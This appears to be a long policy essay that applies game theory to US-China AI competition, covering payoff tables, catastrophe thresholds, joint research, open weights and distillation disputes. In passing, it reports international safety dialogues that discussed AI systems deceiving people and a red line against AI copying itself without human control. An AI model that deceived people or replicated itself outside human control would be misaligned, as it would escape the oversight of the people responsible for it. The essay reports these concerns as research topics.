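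The evidence about what leaders believe is mixed. Li, in the China Focus article, observes that Washington has systematically replaced "safety" with "security" in the names of its institutions, and he takes the new word to imply an advantage to maximise instead of a vulnerability to share. But Perry World House notes that the work on AI safety institutes and standards has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment, where catastrophic harms are recognised as possible. These areas matter most to the shared-danger argument. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), by September 2026 concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. All this suggests that both leaders have heard the argument, but it is much less evidence of whether either would give up a lead because of it.

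Each side also has to believe that the other is sincere. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If officials in Beijing think so, American warnings won't convince them that the United States would hold back, and could make them doubt it more. Thorbecke wants talks with the modest aim of showing each side enough of what the other fears that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for speeding up.

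### Winning as more than survival

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on the assumption that states care only about survival. Under that assumption, winning is no better than a world in which nobody builds, so even a tiny danger puts R above T. In their example, suppose the United States valued a controlled superintelligence of its own at 1.12 instead of 1. Building would then be worth 0.9 × 1.12, or just over 1, whether or not China built too. That is more than the 1 from mutual restraint, so the Stag Hunt would become a form of Deadlock, in which the United States would gain nothing from an agreement. The boundary described earlier depends on the probability of catastrophe and the value of winning, and at a 10% risk a state crosses it by valuing winning about 11% more than mutual restraint.

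Katzke and Futerman defend the assumption by saying that advocates of racing want to prevent a rival from dominating, not to dominate, but the statements they quote make this hard to accept. They cite Dario Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and his phrase "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That phrase describes a permanent advantage over rivals, which is more than survival. The formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* goes further by leaving out the danger altogether.

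Katzke and Futerman could argue instead that the danger is larger. If the combined chance of war and loss of control were 50% instead of 10%, winning would have to be worth twice as much as survival before racing alone became attractive. But the argument would then depend on how likely these dangers are, which they wanted to avoid estimating.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. China's objection is stronger against slowing down than against stopping. If both countries keep developing AI slowly, whoever is behind may stay behind, but if they agree not to build superintelligence, neither comes second in building it. If China would otherwise prefer to race, assurance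 alone would not be enough for an agreement, which would also need a threat such as the one Salib proposes.

### The hunt can still fail

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on Just Security, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a Stag Hunt, each state should want that outcome, but each controls only its own move. Unless the game is Harmony, whether a state should choose restraint depends on what it expects the other to do. The second part of their argument, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, could give each state reason to expect restraint from the other, because it holds that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says explicitly that restraint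 is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments might only need to show each other that they are reliably rational, because each would then know that the other had no reason to defect. That doesn't follow, since two rational governments will still race if each expects the other to.

Mutual racing may also be risk-dominant, depending on the payoffs. The corrected payoff table makes restraint risk-dominant, since its threshold is only 11%, but the example with the 10% risk makes racing risk-dominant by a wide margin. With the example's payoffs, a government that thought its rival equally likely to race or hold back would hold back only if building carried more than a 50% chance of ruin. Hunter Ash was wrong that restraint makes no sense below a 50% risk of ruin, but his claim is roughly right for a government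 that regards defeat as equal to catastrophe and can't tell what its rival is doing.

Better safety research would not necessarily end a race either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes racing an equilibrium under fewer conditions. But even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can, at some levels of danger two firms will still race if each expects the other to.

In an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because if it did, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" A player in a Stag Hunt would have this worry, but a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma might also express it to justify racing. Vance didn't say what the United States would do if it knew that China had paused, which would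 help distinguish the two.

A government might need less assurance if it could stop a rival that cheated. In the example with the 10% risk, suppose the United States held back and had an even chance of detecting a Chinese project and ending it in time, by sabotage or attack. S would rise from 0 to 0.5, and the threshold would fall from 90% to 80%. With a four-in-five chance of success, the threshold would be 50%. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of such a conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. But the lower thresholds hold only if the sabotage or attack doesn't start a larger war, and a high risk of war was one of Katzke and Futerman's main reasons for not racing.

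## Unequal rivals, other games and the claim that there is no race

The games discussed so far mostly have the same payoffs for both countries. But the United States has stronger models and more compute, partly because of its export controls, and a country that is ahead may want different things from one that is behind. Which game they are playing may then depend on the country, with one ranking the outcomes as in a Stag Hunt and the other as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

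### A leader and a laggard

The model of a race to superintelligence by Roussel and colleagues allows for unequal rivals. Four quantities decide what happens:

- The capability gap sets the leader's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control says how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe win would be.
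- Technological uncertainty makes the result depend less on capability and effort.

As before, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The four quantities determine whether each country will race regardless of what the other does, pause regardless, or copy the other's choice. Together, the two countries' attitudes lead to one of four results: both race, both pause, only the leader pauses, or each wants to copy the other, which is a trust game (a Stag Hunt).

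The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. Each entry is the harm from losing control, so 2 means that this catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust game | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
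| 70% | Below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | Never | Above 4.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | Never | 2.9 to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

In the bottom row, where the cost is 2, the leader wins about two times in three if it pauses while the laggard races. When the laggard races, the leader averages 0.57 by pausing and 0.47 by racing, so it pauses. When the leader pauses, the laggard averages 0.18 by racing and 0.10 by pausing, so it races. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 5%, compared with 15% if both race.

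If the cost is still 2 but the leader's chance is 80%, both countries race. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race anyway, so the leader races too. Assurances from the leader can't change this, because the laggard isn't racing out of fear that the leader will cheat. A better second prize can change it. Under the formulas, both countries would pause if the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the value of winning.

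Roussel and colleagues conclude that forced racing dominates when the countries are nearly level, but their formulas only roughly support this. When the countries are exactly level, a race is unavoidable only if the cost is below 1.6. The limit is highest, at about 3.1, when the leader has a 79% chance of winning, so a modest lead is the worst position in this model. The further behind a laggard is, the more it gains from a sprint, until the leader is so far ahead that it can pause alone.

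### Whether a close contest favours a truce

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. They argue that a runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should probably run, but that two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

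An example with invented numbers shows what this argument does and doesn't establish. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −2 and cancelling the race 0, leaving out any danger from the AI itself. A country with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.7 from the race, so it would rather race than cancel, and its game is Deadlock. If its chance falls to 50%, it expects −0.5 and would rather cancel. But if it were sure that its rival had stopped, it could keep racing and get the full 1. Closing the gap has therefore turned Deadlock into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both countries prefer a truce to a race but each would gain by breaking it.

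Goldstein and Salib recognize this problem and propose inspections like those under the New START nuclear treaty, as well as a laboratory that the two countries would run together. The countries would keep the laboratory at the frontier so that a secret national project would struggle to overtake it.

Goldstein and Salib disagree with Roussel and colleagues partly because they are considering a different kind of truce. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause doesn't change the odds of winning, so a leader with a 90% chance before the pause still has a 90% chance afterwards. Goldstein and Salib's truce is meant to give both countries powerful AI at about the same time, so that neither wins. A leader would give up a great deal by agreeing to that, much more than a country that is level with its rival.

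They also disagree about what a small lead is worth. In the winner-takes-all case above, a country that sprints alone from a level start raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, while a leader that already has a 90% chance gains only 8 points. Sprinting is therefore very tempting when the countries are level. Goldstein and Salib think the AI race may instead have "momentum", with each step ahead worth more than the last. In their illustration, AI that is 5% better than a rival's brings a boost of about 5%, but AI that is 10% better brings 20%. The first step is therefore worth 5 points and the second 15. On this view, the incentive to race is strongest for a country that is already ahead and weakest when the countries are level.

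Momentum can make the game a Stag Hunt, which the footrace couldn't, because it lowers T. If a small lead is worth little, a moderate shared danger is enough to put R above T. But this works only if the rival can catch up before the lead becomes valuable. A country that raced ahead in secret might already be on the steep part of the curve when its rival noticed. The flat part may also be short, since even a three-month lead often became enormous in Sytsma's simulations.

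So a close contest favours a truce if leads grow slowly and each country can see what the other is doing, but it favours racing if a single breakthrough would decide the outcome.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. The study recruited 471 people online. Its main analysis covers 338 of them, 44% of whom were from South Africa. Participants played in pairs, with each person acting as a company competing for technological supremacy.

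In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2.

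However, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a single round, taken alone, is Deadlock. Over the whole game the setback changes the payoffs. For players who make the same choice in every round, their formulas give a different game at different levels of risk:

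| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Assurance threshold | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None is high enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Stag Hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Stag Hunt | 3% | 56% |

Raising the risk from 60% to 90% cuts the threshold from 68% to 3%, but it made no difference to how often people chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would, and that people's appetite for gambling would also affect their choices, which it didn't. The table simplifies the game, since a player could choose Unsafe just once and win by half a step at little risk. That is a good reason to choose Unsafe occasionally, but hardly more than half the time.

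The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. Only a new experiment designed to test the effect of position could show whether it is real.

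The experiment provides little evidence about which game two states are in. The main reason for thinking that restraint might be a Stag Hunt is shared danger, but in the experiment the setback hit only the winner who had taken the risk. The prize went to whoever was ahead by any margin, so the experiment couldn't test momentum either. Each player also saw the other's last move, whereas governments often have to guess. The imitation might still carry over to states. If one country visibly cuts corners, the other may follow even though the payoffs haven't changed.

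### When Chicken or Deadlock fits better

In Time in 2023, Katja Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting, thinking that someone else might sprint anyway and be less careful.

The crowd's game depends on how much weight the ice can bear. If one sprinter is likely to break it, nobody gains by sprinting while the others walk, and the game may be a Stag Hunt. If the ice will hold one sprinter but not two, the game is Chicken. Each person would like to be the only sprinter, but would rather walk while another person gets rich than sprint too and drown. Chicken therefore fits two governments if both think that one country racing alone could manage the danger, that a close race would be disastrous, and that losing would be bearable.

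Assurance backfires in Chicken. In the earlier example of a healthy lead (R = 70, T = 77, P = 50, S = 53), a country gains 7 by racing against a rival that holds back and loses 3 by racing against one that races, so it should race if it is more than 30% sure that its rival will hold back. An inspection that shows the rival keeping its promises could therefore start a race. Each country also has an incentive to look too reckless to stop, so that its rival holds back.

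American politicians talk as though losing would be unbearable, and someone who believed that would not swerve in a game of Chicken. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Deadlock fits a government that would rather both countries race than both hold back. A country with a long lead may prefer this, and so may a laggard if racing helps it catch up. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI know-how leaks so easily that a leader's progress often speeds up its rivals. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that a new approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

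Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning if both countries pause, but a 30% chance if both race, because it learns from the leader. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −0.5, mutual racing is worth 0.18 to the laggard and a mutual pause only 0.10. Roussel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each country's odds of winning are the same whether both race or both pause. If the odds differ, a laggard might refuse to pause even if it were certain that the leader would pause too.

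A government could also prefer that both countries build quickly because it sees little danger in AI and wants the economic growth. But it would be odd to call that a race.

### Whether there is a race at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. The leaders wanted companies to adopt AI widely to help move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project.

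Later documents are consistent with this, according to Transformer. China's AI+ plan, its main plan for using AI across the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't brought the country's compute under central control, which a serious state-led attempt to build it would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that the rivalry still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

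These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on his view that people linked to the United States created almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But CNAS, which takes a much harder line on China, reached a similar conclusion. American companies have also had reasons to exaggerate. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government funding, but one official later decided this was a sales pitch.

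Alibaba is harder to fit into this account. Roussel and colleagues mention that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. At a conference in September 2026, the company said it would train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as its largest so far, and that it expected to have more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2032 (Chan Ho-him, *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*, Associated Press, 2026). Wu said at the conference that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking (*Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, Yicai Global, 2026). The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, have also said they want to build AGI.

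A company's ambitions are not a government's, and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it gains from talk of limitless demand. Its timetable is also slower than some American ones; SpaceX, for example, hopes to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. But the shared danger depends on what companies build, so a dangerous system that Alibaba trained to please its cloud customers would be about as dangerous even if nobody in Beijing was trying to beat the United States.

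It is also unclear whether China is holding back by choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little money to commit everything to scale. If China can't race, its current behavior is little evidence of what it would do if it could. The chip shortage may be easing, since Alibaba is now training its next model on its own chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). The state newspaper also says that Chinese developers now compete less on size alone and more on cost and on making models run on Chinese chips.

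If China really is indifferent to being first, this raises p, the probability that it would hold back. That could be enough to make the United States hold back in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the United States would race anyway and expect to win easily.

Arbel and Tokson argue instead that there is nothing to win, because AI has no finish line and leads don't last as knowledge spreads. They accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to copy. They also accept that AI that improved itself could make a lead last, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. If they are right, the first-mover advantage is small, so a small danger would be enough to make restraint a Stag Hunt. Because the contest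 has no end, each side would also have time to respond to a betrayal, which is how repetition turned Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

Grace accepts that people are racing but doubts that racing is in their interest. She writes that a roomful of champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but it isn't a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares AI developers to rival cities, each dragging a huge wooden horse through its gates before the others can. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't tell which by watching the others pull. Whether racing is in developers' interest matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless, and both arguments depend on racing being the best move.

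Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could create one, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the same warning. Each country's investment would look hostile to the other, which would then invest more. This worry fits a Stag Hunt much better than a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both countries would race whatever they heard about each other. In a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 60%, American speeches that lowered China's estimate of p from 70% to 50% would make China race.

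## How much American and Chinese developers share, and what that shows

Nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly, but public records show what American and Chinese researchers and companies share with each other. Cooperating here means sharing useful knowledge about AI with people in the other country, and defecting means withholding it. The two sides share a good deal, but very little of it concerns how to build the most capable systems.

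### Joint papers

Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 9,660 of these papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, compared with 3,560 by American and British researchers. *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (The National, 2025) reports more than 46,000 American-Chinese papers over a decade. China is also the leading AI research partner of Britain and the European Union, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which summarises data up to 2024.

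The number of joint papers grew by about 16% a year from 2010 to 2021, but growth had almost stopped by the end of that period. SCMP, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported a fall from more than 10,000 papers in 2020, while ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found a rise of about 3%. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a later Stanford report that put the rise at 2.1%, the smallest since 2010.

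More recent studies suggest that the two research communities have since moved apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers and concluded that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then gave way to a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, covers 74 technologies and finds that American-Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter now.

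Raw counts of joint papers also don't account for the growth of research in both countries. If joint papers rise from 100 to 150 while each country's output triples, their share of each country's output falls by half. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) corrects for this by comparing the number of papers each pair of countries wrote together with the number expected if countries chose partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. American and Chinese researchers worked together less than expected, and the gap grew between 2000 and 2021. They also cited each other less than expected. In the last five years of that period, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but the two had no such ties with each other.

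American-Chinese collaboration is also weaker in machine learning, the field closest to frontier AI. At 13 leading conferences from 2020 to 2024, it made up about 12.4% of international collaboration overall, but about 8% in machine learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* attributes this to worsening relations between the two countries, but doesn't test other explanations.

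### What the laboratories publish

Even many joint papers would reveal little about frontier systems, because companies build most of these systems. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produces more than 90% of notable AI models, and the most capable models are also the least transparent. Developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. They tend to be more open about safety tests. American laboratories often publish results when they release a model, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published risk evaluations.

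Chinese developers share finished models more freely. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) have all released open weights. They usually publish a technical report with the weights, but not the training data or the full code, so others can use the model but can't rebuild it. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

American companies also release model weights, though rarely for their best models. For example, OpenAI released the weights of a small model called gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, but not those of its stronger GPT-5.

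Some American companies, including Anthropic, won't serve customers in China, so Chinese developers can't legitimately buy access to Claude. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, is free for American developers to download, and Microsoft has offered it to its own customers. But in the autumn of 2026 the American government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

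American laboratories keep secrets from each other as well. The material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research would have been as useful to OpenAI or Google as to DeepSeek. The laboratories do not always give US allies access either. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release.

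These comparisons help isolate the effect of the national rivalry. If OpenAI and Anthropic don't exchange training code even though they share a government and a legal system, then OpenAI's refusal to give its code to DeepSeek is no evidence of a rivalry between countries, because commercial competition is enough to explain it. Access does differ by country, since an American competitor can buy a Claude subscription and a Chinese one can't. Joint papers also show a national difference. Gallo and colleagues found that British and German researchers had moved closer to American ones while Chinese researchers moved away.

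### The dispute over copying

Some know-how passes between American and Chinese developers without its owner's consent. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had distilled it from an OpenAI model. Goldstein and Salib noted at the time that OpenAI had published no evidence.

Later accusations were more specific. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and said they had probably acted with their government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations". Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot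 of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company could send millions of requests to Claude and still owe most of its progress to its own research. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures show how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

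Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile with when the models were released. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those two models until August and September 2025, when R1 was already out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the agencies have the dates wrong. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although anyone is free to use its weights. This doesn't clear the Chinese companies, since Anthropic's account doesn't depend on the advisory.

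China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said that developers everywhere use distillation and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, so the United States was applying a double standard. The ministry has a point about the technique, which both Anthropic and the agencies accept as legitimate in itself. But the two cases differ because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distil it, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers and says the accounts used to collect them were fraudulent.

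Distillation and open release can also carry the same know-how to China and back. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Moonshot then released K2's weights, so if the agencies are right, American companies could download a model built partly on OpenAI's work. OpenAI would have lost something, but some of its American competitors would have gained. Nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. A transfer that harms one American company may therefore do much less harm to the United States as a whole, or even benefit it.

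### What is shared on purpose

An act counts as cooperation, in the narrow sense used earlier, only if its value depends on how the other side responds. Asking whether each kind of transfer would continue if nothing came back separates deliberate sharing from the rest:

| What passes between the countries | Main direction | Would it continue if nothing came back? | What kind of transfer it is |
|---|---|---|---|
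| Joint papers | Both ways | No, because each paper needs authors from both countries | Deliberate sharing |
| Safety dialogues and joint statements | Both ways | Probably not for long | Deliberate sharing |
| Open weights | Both ways, but more from China | Yes, while it wins users | Business strategy |
| Answers copied against the owner's wishes | Mostly from the United States | Yes, until the owner stops it | Leakage |

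The safety dialogues are the clearest case of cooperation. Li's essay in China Focus describes five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading researchers from both countries since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human control. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed how AI systems might deceive people. Private foundations pay for much of this kind of work, which helps it continue when relations between the governments are bad.

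But the participants risk little by attending, because they exchange definitions, warnings and opinions and don't have to hand over models or training methods. Even so, Li reports that Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's. Trust would be a much bigger problem for an exchange of unpublished test results from frontier laboratories than it is for a joint report.

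### One record, two games

Suppose each country must decide whether to share the unpublished details of its safety tests. Receiving the other's details is worth 4, and giving away its own costs 3 because some capability know-how leaks. If that is all there is to it, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 1 | −3 |
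| **You withhold** | 4 | 0 |

Sharing leaves a country 3 worse off whatever the other does, so both withhold and get 0.

Now suppose that combining the two sets of results reveals dangers that neither country could find alone, and that this is worth another 5 to each of them. The game is then a Stag Hunt:

| Stag Hunt | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | 6 | −3 |
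| **You withhold** | 4 | 0 |

The assurance threshold is 60%, meaning that a country does better by sharing only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the other will share. If each country puts that chance at only 40%, sharing is worth 0.6 on average and withholding is worth 1.6. Both then withhold and get 0, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two tables differ only in the top left cell, the payoff when both countries share. As long as both withhold, an outsider can't observe that payoff, so another ten years of withholding wouldn't reveal whether it is 1 or 6.

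Limited sharing still slightly favors a Prisoner's Dilemma, since players in a Stag Hunt might have shared more. How much it does so depends on how often both players in a Stag Hunt would withhold. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two games are equally likely and assumes that players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma always withhold. If distrust would lead both players to withhold in 90% of Stag Hunts, seeing both countries withhold should raise this person's confidence in a Prisoner's Dilemma from 50% to only 53%. If half of Stag Hunts would end in sharing, it should rise to 67%. The smaller change seems closer to the truth, given how little the two governments trust each other.

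Changes in how much the two countries share might be more informative than the amount they share. In a Stag Hunt, countries should share less as trust falls, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma trust makes no difference. The decline in joint research since 2019 would fit a Stag Hunt if falling trust caused it, but the payoffs also changed during that period. ASPI links the decline to American security policies, especially the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that mostly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. A professor who still trusted a colleague in Beijing might have stopped working with them for fear of prosecution.

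A dispute in March 2026 raises a similar difficulty. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, announced a rule that in effect barred companies under American sanctions, such as Huawei, from submitting papers. The China Association for Science and Technology responded with a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. NeurIPS then apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to restrict more than the law required. The association stopped cooperating because it believed, partly by mistake, that the other side had stopped first.

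Players in a stag hunt who misread each other behave like this, but so do players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperate until the other defects, and annual conferences are repeated. We could tell the two games apart if we knew whether the association would have kept cooperating in a final round, when it had nothing more to gain from a good reputation, but no such round has taken place.

### Whether open weights count against either game

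Chinese developers have kept releasing open weights while the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. In both tables, a side that shares while the other withholds gets −3, the worst payoff, so the releases are evidence against both games, at least as descriptions of the choice to release a model.

The likely explanation is that release brings a benefit of its own. Open models attract users and developers, and can bring business to a company's paid services. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to which Chinese models had attracted more use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row by early September 2026. If this benefit is worth 5 to the company that releases, the top row of each table rises by 5:

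| Game before the benefit | R | T | P | S | Game after the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Harmony |
| Stag Hunt | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Harmony |

Any benefit above 3, the loss from sharing, has the same effect in both tables. Open release therefore can't show which game the two countries would be playing in decisions that bring no such benefit, such as whether to share unpublished test results or exercise restraint.

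The releases may reveal a little more about the Chinese government, which could forbid them. It presumably would if it thought any help to American developers would endanger it. Instead, China has let its companies publish their models for years. Its draft export controls of October 2026 would also exempt technology that is already public, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. This is mild evidence that Beijing doesn't see every transfer of AI as a gain for its rival and a loss for itself.

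But China has given up little through these releases so far. American laboratories with stronger models learn less from Chinese weights than weaker developers do, and foreign users may come to depend on Chinese technology. A leading company has more to lose by sharing its weights. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max. A better test will come if a Chinese company takes a clear lead and has to decide whether to give away a model that its American competitors can't match.

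## How monitoring, secrecy and trust change the outcome

American engineers who download DeepSeek's open weights learn something about how DeepSeek builds its models. They don't learn whether China would keep a promise to stop training larger ones, or how capable its unreleased models are. A government that wants "transparency" from its rival could be asking for any of these things, and they affect the game differently:

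| What a country learns about its rival | What this changes | Does it make restraint easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rival has stopped | How confident it is of the rival's restraint, and how long cheating can stay hidden | Usually |
| How capable the rival is | What it expects to gain by racing | Sometimes |
| How the rival builds its systems | What it can build itself | It depends on the gap between them |

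### Knowing how strong the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another, even though much of the fear in an arms race comes from not knowing how far the other side has got.

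*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general version for two states. Each state has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works without causing a disaster for both states.

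*Racing to the Precipice* covers the case in which the better performer always wins. Suppose that each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and that losing is as bad as a disaster. Solving the model for this case gives:

| What each state knows | Safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
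| Both capabilities | The winner's equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1 | 42% |

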